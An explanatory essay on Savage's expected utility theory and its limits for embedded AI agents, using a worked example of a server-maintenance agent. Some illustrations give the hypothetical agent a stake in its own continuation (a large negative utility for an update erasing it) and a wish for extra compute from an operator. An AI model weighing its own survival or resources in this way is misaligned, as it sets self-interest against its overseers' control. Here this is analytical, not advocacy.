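# Savage's expected utility theory and AI agents that are part of the world they model

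## Savage's theory and the agent that is part of its world

Savage's expected utility theory is an account of rational choice under uncertainty. It starts from an agent's preferences among acts. If those preferences are consistent in certain ways, the agent chooses as if it assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome (a number for how much it values that outcome) and always took the act with the highest utility on average. The American statistician Leonard Savage presented the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. Economists usually call it subjective expected utility theory, because the probabilities are the agent's own and need not match any frequency in the world.

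Savage's theory combines two older lines of work. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, trace one to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who inferred a person's probabilities from the bets that the person would accept. The other comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who took probabilities as known and derived utilities from choices among lotteries. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

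Savage's derivation works only for decision problems of a certain form. That form fits a bettor at a racetrack, whose bet does not affect the race. It may fit an AI agent less well, because the agent may run on the machines it manages, people may predict what it will do, and it is certainly smaller than the world it has to model. Whether anyone can describe or design such an agent in Savage's terms depends at least as much on the form of the problem as on the axioms.

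### States, consequences and acts

Savage uses "the world" to mean whatever the agent is uncertain about, from a single egg to the whole history of the universe. A state is a description of that world detailed enough to determine, together with an act, what happens. Exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. For a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, and "exactly one egg is rotten" is an event containing twelve of them. A consequence is anything the agent cares about that can happen to the agent or the world, such as money, health or the well-being of others.

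Savage's first decision table is about an omelet. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish making the omelet. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and you must either use it or waste it.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
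| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act. Formally, an act is a function f that assigns a consequence f(s) to every state s, so two rows with the same entries in every column would be the same act.

The scheme can also handle uncertainty about an act's consequences and decisions that come later. A cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, in which case he does not know what to write in the top right cell. Savage's solution is to include this unknown fact in the states. There are then four states, because the egg may be good or rotten, and one rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelet. If a ruined omelet would require a further decision, the act includes that decision, as in "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong". A whole policy then counts as one act, and the agent chooses it once. Savage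 admitted that nobody could plan a lifetime this way, or even a game of chess. In practice the agent uses what he called a small world, a coarse list of states for one decision, rather than the grand world, which leaves nothing out.

The remaining ingredient is preference. Loosely, an agent prefers f to g if it would choose f when those were the only two acts available. Savage wanted to determine an agent's preferences from its decisions, at least in principle, and distrusted introspection as a test. He saw two uses for his postulates. One is to predict how people behave, though he thought the postulates were crude for this purpose. The other, which he cared about, is to give a person a standard, like logic, for checking his own decisions for consistency. Both uses have counterparts for machines. An engineer may want to know whether a trained system chooses as the theory predicts, or may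 want to build a system that does.

### The seven postulates

An event is null if the agent's preferences between acts never depend on what those acts would bring if the event occurred. The theory will assign null events probability zero. The postulates, in plain words, are as follows.

- P1: The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive, so that if it does not prefer f to g, or g to h, it does not prefer f to h.
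- P2: Where two acts have the same consequences, it makes no difference to the agent's preference between them what those shared consequences are.
- P3: The agent ranks any two consequences in the same order given any event that is not null.
- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: There is at least one pair of consequences of which the agent prefers one to the other.
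- P6: If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that putting any consequence whatever there, in either act, leaves the preference standing.
- P7: If an act is no better than any of the consequences that a second act could bring, it is no better than the second act, and the same holds with "no worse" for "no better".

Pawitan and Lee illustrate P2, Savage's sure-thing principle, with three horses. One bet pays $100 if horse A wins, and another pays $100 if horse B wins. If both bets are changed to also pay $100 when horse C wins, someone who preferred the bet on A must still prefer it, because the added payment is the same for both. Most of the well-known disputes over Savage's theory concern this postulate. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of lottery choices in which most people violate it, as Savage did when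 he first saw them. On reflection, he decided that he had made a mistake and reversed one of his two preferences.

P3 and P4 separate belief from value. In Savage's example, a person packing for a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. He prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that there was no water near the picnic, which seems to violate P3. Savage replied that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit. P3 is therefore partly an instruction about how finely to describe consequences. P4 gives a meaning to "more probable". Suppose a person will win a dollar if he correctly picks out a good egg, and he can choose between a brown egg and a white one. If he picks the brown egg, he finds it more probable that the brown one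 is good, and his choice should be the same if the prize is a penny.

P5 merely excludes an agent to which nothing matters. P6 is more demanding. No finite list of states can satisfy it, so the omelet table, which has two, does not. Savage's remedy was to add a coin to the description of the world. Ten tosses divide each state of the egg into 1,024 finer ones, and more tosses divide it further. P6 also rules out infinitely good or bad consequences. Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, imagines a person who accepts the other six postulates but must reject P6 because she would not bet her life against a penny at any odds. But Savage thought that nobody who would cross a street to greet a friend really treats death as infinitely bad. P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

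### The theorem

Preferences that satisfy the postulates yield numbers in roughly three steps. The agent's bets rank all events from least to most probable. The coin then makes it possible to assign numerical probabilities to the ranked events. Suppose the cook regards the coin as fair, so that each sequence of ten tosses has probability 1/1,024. If he would rather bet a dollar on the sixth egg being rotten than on the tosses matching one of 204 given sequences, but would prefer the bet on the tosses if there were 205 sequences, then his probability for a rotten egg lies between 0.1992 and 0.2002. With more tosses, this range can be made as narrow as one likes.

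Savage's theory derives utilities last, using the probabilities. Suppose "no omelet" has utility 0 and "six-egg omelet" has utility 1. If the cook is indifferent between a five-egg omelet for certain and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of the six-egg omelet and a 0.1 chance of none, then the five-egg omelet has utility 0.9.

The result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. If an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7, there is a probability P on events and a utility u on consequences such that the agent prefers f to g exactly when f has the higher value of

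U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all states s. (With infinitely many states an integral replaces the sum. The columns of a small table are then events in a finer world, and the sum runs over the columns.)

The theorem also shows that P is unique, meaning that no other probability represents the same preferences in this form. The utility u is unique up to scale and zero point, so a·u + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. A utility of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, but we can ask whether the step from 5 to 7 is as large as the step from 7 to 9. The postulates also imply that u is bounded. Savage did not know this in 1954 and was surprised when he and Peter Fishburn discovered it later.

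Savage's theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, but people seldom reason in that direction. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that a man deciding about the omelet asks himself how likely the egg is to be good and how much he minds washing a saucer, and forms his preferences from the answers. A designer who writes a probability model and a utility function into a machine also starts with probabilities and utilities. An observer who has only the machine's choices to go on needs to work in the theorem's direction.

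### What the setup builds in

Gaifman and Liu separate the postulates from what they call the formal structure, which consists of the states, the consequences, the acts (functions from states to consequences), and the preference relation. The postulates constrain preferences only after the structure is in place, so a person can find all seven compelling and still face a decision that the structure does not fit. Four assumptions matter here, and none of them appears as such among P1 to P7.

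In Savage's theory, the set of states is given before the agent has any preferences. The set includes every possibility, and exactly one state is true. The theory has no procedure for producing or revising the set.

Act-state independence is the assumption that the probability of a state does not depend on which act the agent chooses. It is also part of the setup, and it is easy to miss in Savage's notation because the formula simply writes the probability as P(s), without mentioning the act f. Molnar explicitly assumes that neither the menu of choices nor the decision itself changes the state of the world. The assumption is harmless in the omelet example, because reaching for the bowl does not make an egg go bad.

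A constant act has the same consequence in every state. Savage uses such acts to define preferences between consequences. The agent prefers a swim to a shower if it prefers the act that yields a swim in every state to the act that yields a shower in every state. Savage doesn't list the existence of constant acts as a postulate, but Gaifman and Liu show that his derivation of utilities needs one for each consequence. The usual way to supply them is to let the agent's preferences range over the full set of acts, which contains every function from states to consequences. The omelet table has six distinct consequences and two states, so the full set has 6² = 36 acts, of which the cook can perform three. Molnar thinks including the extra acts is harmless, since it need not change the agent's existing preferences. Gaifman and Liu disagree, because some of the extra acts would require a miracle,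 such as making a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one.

How to interpret P depends partly on state-independent utility, the assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state. The formula makes this assumption because u depends only on the consequence f(s). P3 is weaker, since it requires only that the agent's ranking of consequences stay the same across states. Pawitan and Lee give the example of insurance, where the utility of money changes with a person's health. If a consequence is worth more in some states than in others, P may reflect the agent's values as well as its beliefs, even though it is the only probability that fits the formula.

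### An agent inside its environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the environment she is trying to change, with no screen or controller separating her from it, and which action she takes is a fact about that environment.

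Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she models. Other things in that world can change her and predict what she does. According to Demski and Garrabrant, embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as the things around them. These four properties are connected. An agent can rebuild itself only because it has parts, and an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case it is no longer obvious where the agent ends.

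AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized learning agent, is a worked-out mathematical model of Alexei. It assigns probabilities to all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this type dualistic, and they find the same dualistic assumption throughout current theories of rational agency.

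Savage's agent resembles Alexei. The states correspond to the games Alexei might be playing, the acts to ways of pressing the buttons, and the consequences to what appears on the screen. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game would respond to a given input. Savage likewise accepts that a person who conforms to his theory cannot be uncertain about any mathematical statement that can be proved or disproved, and could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand.

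Still, Savage did not stipulate that the agent stands outside the world. His largest example of a world is the entire past, present and future of the universe, which would have to include the person deciding. But a state of that world already specifies which act the person performs, so it is hard to see what the table's entries for the other acts mean in that state's column. Savage did not discuss this problem when he chose his definitions. His objection to so large a world was that it was too vague to use.

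### The update example

The four assumptions can be examined one at a time in a small example. An AI agent maintains a server and must either deploy a new software update now or test it first. The update is sound with probability 0.8 and faulty with probability 0.2. Deploying a sound update immediately is the best outcome, while deploying a faulty one brings the server down. Testing delays a sound update a little. If the update is faulty, the test exposes the fault and the server stays on its old version.

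| Act | Update sound (0.8) | Update faulty (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Test first | 7 | 5 | 6.6 |

Neither act is better in both columns, so the choice depends on the probabilities. Deploying now has expected utility 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. Testing first has expected utility 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, so the agent should test first. Doubling every utility and adding 40 changes the totals to 48 and 53.2 but doesn't change the choice.

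Let q be the agent's probability that the update is faulty. Deploying now gains 3 over testing if the update is sound and loses 25 if it is faulty, so deploying is better only when 3(1 − q) > 25q, which means q < 3/28, or about 0.107. The agent's q is 0.2, well above that threshold, so it runs the test. An observer who knew the utilities and saw this choice could conclude only that q was at least about 0.107. To work out that q is 0.2, the observer would need the agent's preferences among many other acts, including bets against something like Savage's coin.

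So far the agent could be Alexei, watching the server through a screen. Suppose instead that it runs on the server it maintains, and that the developers who write the updates can read its logs. The table may then need more than two columns, because a bad update might alter the agent as well as the server. Using 0.2 in both rows is correct only if the developers are equally careful whether or not they expect the agent to test their work. Savage's method also requires the agent to rank all sixteen acts that assign one of the four consequences to each of the two states, although it can perform only two of them. One of the other fourteen crashes the server whether the update is sound or faulty. Finally, assigning −20 to a crash in every state assumes that a crash always matters equally to the agent, even if the update has changed what the agent is trying to do.

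## Listing the possible states in advance

Savage's theory starts from a fixed list of states. The states must exclude one another, since otherwise their probabilities could add up to more than 1. They must cover every possibility, since an act has no consequence in a state that is not on the list. Each state must also be detailed enough to determine the consequence of every act.

Adding the necessary detail makes the list of states longer. Suppose that a faulty update crashes the server only when traffic is heavy. Then the state "faulty" does not determine what happens if the agent deploys now, so the agent has to split that column in two. Each further yes-or-no question that matters can double the number of states. Ten questions can give 1,024 states, and thirty can give more than a billion.

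If detail doesn't matter, the agent can easily make its list of states exhaustive by adding a third column headed "anything else". But nobody could fill in that column, because nobody knows what deploying the update would lead to in those states.

### Small worlds

Savage described the difficulty with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He took the first to mean choosing a plan for every contingency before acting. His formal theory follows this proverb, but he meant people to apply it within small worlds, where they can make such a plan. They follow the second proverb by dealing with one small world at a time. Savage could not say how to choose a small world. He thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience, and that people largely agree on it in practice.

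In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore distinguishes more sharply between small worlds, where it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large worlds, where there are some bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them. He concludes that Bayesian decision theory, the usual modern name for Savage's approach, is valid only in small worlds, and he attributes this view to Savage. He also reads the second half of Savage's book as an attempt, usually considered a failure, to develop a different theory for large worlds. The attribution is fair in that Savage did not think it feasible to apply his theory directly to a large world. But in the passage with the proverbs, Savage proposes isolating a small world within the large one and applying the same theory there.

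Binmore's restriction makes sense given how a Bayesian agent learns. When evidence rules out some of the states, the agent rescales the probabilities of the others so that they again add up to 1. This procedure never adds a state to the list, so if something happens that is impossible in every listed state, the agent has no states left to assign probability to.

Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, infers from the restriction that expected utility theory limits AI systems to narrow applications, which are small worlds, and that concerns about whether their goals match ours may therefore be somewhat less urgent. But Binmore's restriction concerns where the theory gives good advice, and it does not prevent a machine from operating elsewhere. An agent with a two-column table will keep deploying updates after something happens that neither column covers.

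### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its world cannot store an accurate, detailed model of that world, because the agent is smaller than the world. This doesn't rule out a complete list of states, because a short program can define a very long list. A server with one gigabyte of memory has about eight billion bits, which gives 2 to the power of eight billion possible memory contents. A one-line program can assign a probability to every one of them, for example by treating each bit as an independent toss of a fair coin. Demski and Garrabrant grant that a small agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its world but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

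A small agent can't tell all the states apart. An agent with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ different memory contents. If the relevant detail in its world takes n + 10 bits to describe, each memory content must correspond to 1,024 states of the world on average. The agent can spread its probability over all of them, but it can't record which one is true.

The agent also cannot always calculate expected utility exactly. With 300 yes-or-no questions there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. There are shortcuts if the questions are independent, but nobody knows any for most of the ways the questions could depend on each other. The agent can instead estimate expected utility by averaging over a sample of states. But a sample of 10,000 will miss a one-in-a-million disaster 99 times out of 100, and that disaster may matter most to the decision.

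The agent also can't, in general, run a full simulation of a world that contains it and finish before the simulated events happen in the real world. The simulated agent would be running a simulation too, and so on without end. A program can contain a complete copy of its own source code, so self-description alone doesn't cause the difficulty.

The agent is too small to store a table with a separate entry for each state, or to answer many questions exactly, but a short rule might still generate an exhaustive list. A more serious problem is that the rule's list may omit the true state. For example, the coin-tossing program covers everything that could be in the server's memory but leaves out a flood in the building. Demski and Garrabrant point out that many of the usual guarantees fail without the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent may still predict almost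 as well as its best hypothesis, but its probabilities may swing back and forth forever, its estimate of an average may be off by any amount, and it may misidentify what causes what.

Demski and Garrabrant's other worry is that the world contains the agent's own reasoning. They imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, whose builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No map of the finished road can then be accurate. The list of states can still include every possible route, but the right probabilities for those routes depend on which probabilities the mapmaker publishes. *Embedded Agency* describes one proposed solution, in which the reasoner randomizes whenever a definite answer would make itself false. This requires unlimited computing power, so a small agent cannot use it in practice.

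### Knowing every logical consequence

In Savage's theory, each state on the list is a consistent description of the world, so anything provable is true in every state. An event that contains every state has probability 1, so the agent is certain of everything provable, including the value of the ten-thousandth digit of pi. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience.

It matters more for the server than for the omelet. The agent has the update's source code. Suppose it also knows the machine and the traffic, and the program is deterministic. Then what the agent already knows logically determines whether the update will crash the server. If the agent met Savage's standard, it would read the code and assign a crash a probability of 0 or 1. It assigns 0.2 because it hasn't done that reasoning, and running the test is one way to do it.

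Savage knew that this was a limitation. The mathematician George Polya had proposed studying how probable mathematical conjectures are, but Savage doubted that this would ever lead to a truly formal theory. Savage noted that de Finetti was more optimistic, and later added that Ian Hacking had argued in 1967 that a formal theory could include mathematical uncertainty.

A designer can keep both columns, even though one of them is logically impossible. The arithmetic still works, but someone who has worked out more of the consequences can offer the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets that it considers fair but that loses money whatever happens. More computation won't make the agent perfectly consistent. According to Demski and Garrabrant, no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, and if an agent just updates on each new proof, its beliefs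 may oscillate wildly. Logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and others developed, requires protection only against bets that someone could find with a limited amount of computation.

### Whether the list belongs to the agent or the modeller

A defender of Savage can reply that all this asks too much of the agent. The theorem shows that the agent chooses as if it had probabilities over a set of states. That set belongs to the person modelling the agent and need not be in the agent's memory. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, notes that economists often switch between treating the states as an observer's hypothesis about how the agent sees the world and treating them as the agent's own concepts. Economists who care mainly about observable behavior prefer the first interpretation. Savage had the second in mind, because he wanted a standard that a person could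 apply to his own decisions.

Demski and Garrabrant have some sympathy with the defender. They imagine a programmer who complains that nobody could ever run a theorist's model, and a theorist who replies that it was never meant to be run. They side with the theorist, but add that what makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain. They think an embedded agent has to solve problems that AIXI, the idealized agent that stands outside its world, never faces, and not just rougher versions of AIXI's problems.

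The defender's reply is good enough for an engineer who wants to describe how an existing agent chooses between deploying and testing, and who can list the possible states herself. It does not help a designer who writes the list into the agent, because the agent's list will lack any state the designer forgets.

The modeller's list can fail even as a description if the agent's choices depend on how the agent itself divides up the possibilities. Dietrich gives an example with two countries, neither of which is likely to attack the other. A person who considers the two attacks separately finds each implausible and concludes that war is unlikely. If the same person thinks only of "war", he may find it likely, because he doesn't notice that a war would have to start with one of those two attacks. On the modeller's list, "war" and "one country attacks the other" are the same event, but the person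 would bet on it at different odds depending on the description, so no single probability fits both bets.

### Using coarser states

The easiest way to shorten the list is to make the states coarser. Savage wanted small worlds to neglect some distinctions between states without ignoring any states outright. If the world consists of one brown egg, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state. If the world is the whole dozen, the same words describe a set of 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten. Savage did allow that dropping states may be useful when the person regards them as virtually impossible.

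The difference between coarse states and missing ones matters for an agent that may have overlooked something. Dietrich imagines a planner who must decide where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The planner's states are coarse if he considers a tsunami but not the direction it might come from, and his list of states is incomplete if he never thinks of a tsunami. Coarser states save memory and computation, but using them doesn't add possibilities the agent has overlooked.

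Consequences in a small world are also less certain than they look. In Savage's example, Jones has a thousand dollars and can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep the money. How much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the cash. A consequence in the small world is therefore an act in the grand world, with uncertain results of its own. Savage conceded that a true consequence is an idealization that perhaps nobody can ever approximate well.

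The same is true of the server. "The server goes down" might mean a two-minute outage or the loss of a week's data, and −20 can only be an average over such cases. Savage found that a small world built on such averages can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield probabilities that conflict with those of the grand world. He thought such a conflict unlikely, but he had no practical test for it. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's rival theory does without complete states, so it doesn't require choosing a level of detail.

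### Adding states later

To fill a gap, an agent has to add states. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø worked out how its probabilities should then change, and called the result reverse Bayesianism. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it takes probability away from all the old events in the same proportion, so that the ratio between any two of them stays the same. If the new possibility gets probability k, the probability of each old event E changes from P(E) to

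P′(E) = (1 − k) P(E).

If the agent later rules out the new possibility, ordinary Bayesian learning divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − k, which returns them to their original values.

As Dietrich explains, Karni and Vierø take the acts, rather than a list of states, as given and define a state as a function from acts to consequences that specifies what each act would lead to. The server's agent has two acts and four consequences, which gives 4² = 16 states, of which the original table uses only two. If the agent thinks of a new consequence, the list expands to include possibilities it did not cover, so a fifth consequence would bring the total to 5² = 25. A new act instead divides the existing states more finely. With a third act and the original four consequences, each of the sixteen states splits into four, giving 4³ = 64.

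Dietrich's theory stays closer to Savage's. Acts are still functions from states to consequences, but the agent can have different lists of states and consequences in each context. Dietrich proves from six axioms that the agent maximizes expected utility in every context and follows three rules when it moves from one context to another. The utilities of consequences that appear in both contexts may change only in scale and zero point. The probabilities of events that appear in both change in proportion, as in reverse Bayesianism. Some events, such as coin tosses, must have probabilities that never change. If the lists are the same in every context, Dietrich's axioms reduce to Savage's.

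One advantage is that the agent's list can be finite. Savage's P6 requires infinitely many states, which is awkward for an agent that can think of only finitely many things at a time. But Dietrich defines the agent's states as groups of "objective" states, which only an omniscient observer could list. The drawback is that the theorist has to assume these objective states exist, though without having to know what they are.

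### An update that may erase the agent

Suppose the server's agent discovers that the update may erase the agent's own process, a possibility it had never considered. It gives this a probability of 0.1. Under reverse Bayesianism, it then lowers "sound" from 0.8 to 0.72 and "faulty" from 0.2 to 0.18, which keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. The agent also needs two new utilities, one for deploying such an update and one for testing it. Deploying it would leave the server unmaintained, which the agent values at −30. Testing takes place on a separate machine, so it exposes the problem safely, and the server stays on its old version.

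| Act | Sound (0.72) | Faulty (0.18) | Erases the agent (0.10) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −20 | −30 | 0.6 |
| Test first | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.44 |

Testing was already the better act, and its advantage is now larger. The decision here would be the same for any value of k, but in other cases it can depend on k. If the update were more reliable, with only a 0.05 probability of being faulty, then before the discovery deploying it would have an expected utility of 8.5 and testing it 6.9, so the agent should deploy. After the discovery, deploying would still be better if k is below about 0.044, and testing would be better above that. The agent should therefore deploy if k is 0.04 and test if k is 0.1.

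Reverse Bayesianism gives no reason to choose either number, because it only determines how the old events share the remaining probability once k is known. The agent might estimate k from its own record. If two of the last twenty updates did something it hadn't thought of, 0.1 is a reasonable guess, provided this update resembles the earlier ones. The agent has to judge that resemblance itself, since Savage's postulates don't determine which cases are similar.

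The agent must also decide whether it has found a new state or part of an old one. The figures above assume that it had not counted updates that erase it as faulty. If erasing the agent is just one way of being faulty, the original 0.2 already covers it, and the natural revision is 0.8 for sound, 0.1 for erasing the agent and 0.1 for other faults. But Dietrich's rule doesn't require that revision. Only "sound" appears unchanged on both lists, so there is no ratio between old states to preserve. Now that the agent sees the two kinds of fault separately, it may decide that faults are more likely than it had thought.

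The 4 to 1 ratio is also questionable. Suppose the agent made its discovery by reading the installer's code and finding that it deletes files without checking what they are. The code is then evidence of how carefully the developers work. If such carelessness is twice as common in faulty updates as in sound ones, ordinary Bayesian updating changes the ratio to 2 to 1, and the three probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Reverse Bayesianism is justified in keeping the old ratio only if the discovery brings no evidence about the old states. But an agent usually discovers a possibility by coming across evidence.

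All this assumes that the agent thinks of the possibility in time. If an update erases the agent before the agent has considered that updates can do this, it will no longer exist to revise its probabilities.

### Agents that expect to be surprised

In standard models, an agent that has been surprised several times still makes no allowance for further surprises. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents that learn how causes and effects are connected, and that abandon their beliefs when they observe something those beliefs cannot explain. However often this happens, each agent is certain that one of its current models is true. It may give something up to find out which one, but it sees no value in looking for a model it doesn't have.

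To remedy this, *Unintended Consequences* proposes an agent that knows its set of models may be incomplete but does not know what is missing. This is different from assigning a small probability to something unlikely. If the agent could name the missing models, it could add them to the set and give them some probability.

Modica's *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (1991) built a similar suspicion into Savage's theory. Modica's agent knows that an act that seems to bring the same consequence in every state may turn out otherwise. It therefore gives the act a value closer to a neutral point than the value of the consequence itself. A number between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent trusts its list of states. If the number is 0.9 and the neutral point is 0, an apparent guarantee of 10 counts as 9 and an apparent guarantee of −20 counts as −18.

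In the original update table, this reduces the value of deploying from 4 to 3.6 and the value of testing from 6.6 to 5.94, so the agent still tests first. Distrust matters when the agent compares an act with a consequence it could have directly, but all its real options are acts. An observer who saw only its choices among acts could not distinguish distrust from slightly different utilities.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem in an artificial agent that learns by trial and error how valuable each state is (a "state" here is a situation the agent can be in). When an action takes the agent to a state it did not know existed, it chooses the action with the highest average estimated value across the states it knows. It then adds the new state to its list, with the average value of the known states as a first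 estimate, and corrects the estimate as it gains experience.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the average reward this agent loses per round, compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start, shrinks toward zero as it plays more rounds. The proof depends on what they call the homeland condition, which is that an unknown state is very likely to be no better than the average known one. This makes the average an optimistic estimate of an unknown state's value, which the learning method needs so that the agent does not neglect states that might be good.

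This optimism is dangerous for the agent on the server. Its four original utilities average 0.5, so the same method would initially assign its own erasure a utility of 0.5, when the correct value is −30. Zhu and colleagues' agent can recover from such mistakes because it returns to the starting point after every round and tries again, but an erased agent can't. The method therefore provides a value for a newly found state only where mistakes are survivable, and it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely such states are before the agent reaches one.

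### Deriving the states from choices

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start without a list of states, because real options do not come with one. People choose among actions like "buy 100 shares of IBM", and some choices depend on a test, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, else buy Google". The paper therefore treats options as small computer programs, which the agent builds from a finite set of basic actions and a finite set of yes-or-no tests using "if", "then" and "else". Testing the update first becomes "if the update passes the tests, deploy it, else keep the old version".

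The agent has preferences among these programs. Blume and colleagues prove that if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are states, consequences, a probability and a utility such that the agent prefers one program to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The states are derived from the agent's preferences, as probabilities and utilities are in Savage's theorem. An observer can therefore check whether an agent maximizes expected utility without first deciding what its states are. The agent need not be able to compare every pair of programs, but if it can't, representing its preferences may require several probability distributions or utility functions.

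This approach can also describe agents that are not logically omniscient. Blume and colleagues use an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group was told that out of 100 patients, 90 survive surgery and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 survive radiation and 22 are alive after five years. Another group received the same figures as numbers of deaths. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. If "90 live" and "10 die" are the same event, one probability and one utility function can't explain the difference. Blume and colleagues treat the two descriptions as separate tests, which an agent may or may not realize are equivalent.

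For agents with limited reasoning power, they also allow states in which a test and its negation are both true, or neither is. The server's agent could then be uncertain about a fact that its source code already determines. This gives the observer a more realistic model of the agent, but it breaks a basic rule of probability, because the probabilities of "the update is sound" and "the update is not sound" need no longer add up to 1.

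An agent inside its world can write and run programs, so choosing among programs is more natural for it than choosing among functions on complete states. But the tests in those programs still come from a language fixed in advance, an assumption that Blume and colleagues compare with Savage's assumption of given states. If the language has no test for whether an update deletes the agent's own process, the agent cannot write a program that depends on the answer.

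## Making the states independent of the agent's acts

Savage's formula gives each state the same probability in every row of the table. An agent can therefore go wrong even with an exhaustive list of states if its choice of act makes some states more or less likely.

Suppose the agent on the server wants more computing power. It must again choose between deploying an update now and testing it first, and a human operator either grants it extra compute or refuses. The agent's utilities are as follows.

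| Act | Operator grants compute | Operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | 2 |
| Test first | 8 | 0 |

Deploying is better by 2 in both columns. If the grant has probability p whatever the agent does, deploying has expected utility 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p and testing has expected utility 8p. Deploying is better for every p, so the agent doesn't need to estimate p. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, which means choosing one act over another because it has a better consequence in every state.

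Anyone who accepts Savage's postulates has to accept dominance reasoning in a table like this. If we change deploying by lowering the 10 in the first column to 8, then by P2 and P3 the new act is worse, or equally good if the agent treats a grant as a null event. Lowering the 2 in the second column to 0 then gives us testing, and again makes the act worse unless a refusal is null. The two columns can't both be null, so by P1 testing is worse than deploying.

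Now suppose that the operator favors caution, so the grant has probability 0.9 if the agent tests and 0.1 if it deploys. Deploying has expected utility 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and testing has expected utility 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. Dominance reasoning led to the worse act because it compared the acts one column at a time and ignored how the choice of act affects the probability of each column. Testing yields 2 less than deploying in either column, but a grant adds 8 to the utility of either act. Testing is therefore better whenever it raises the probability of a grant by more than 2/8, or 25 percentage points.

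The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If he dislikes studying, he could argue that he will either pass or fail, and that in either case he would rather not have studied. This argument ignores how studying affects his chance of passing. A designer can make the same mistake with data. If the agent has tested half of its past updates, the overall grant rate in its logs will be about 0.5. Using 0.5 in both rows gives 6 for deploying and 4 for testing.

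### Causes and signs

The probability of a state can vary with the act for two reasons. The act may change the state (causal dependence), or it may only be a sign of what the state already is (evidential dependence). Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which someone who relies on correlations alone stops going to the doctor to avoid a diagnosis. Going to the doctor is evidence of illness, but staying at home does not cure it.

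In a definition Dorst quotes, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper call a state S causally independent of the choice between acts A and B if S would hold under both acts or under neither. S is evidentially independent of the choice if P(S | A) = P(S | B), where P(S | A) is the agent's probability for S given that the agent does A. This can differ from P(S | do(A)), Pearl's notation for the probability of S when someone intervenes to bring A about.

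The doctor example has evidential dependence without causal dependence, but there can also be causal dependence without evidential dependence. Suppose a switch turns a lamp off if it was on and on if it was off, and the agent can't see the lamp. If the lamp is initially equally likely to be on or off, it has a 0.5 chance of being on whether or not the agent uses the switch. Using the switch always changes the lamp's state, but it gives no evidence about whether the lamp is on.

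### An operator who responds to the act

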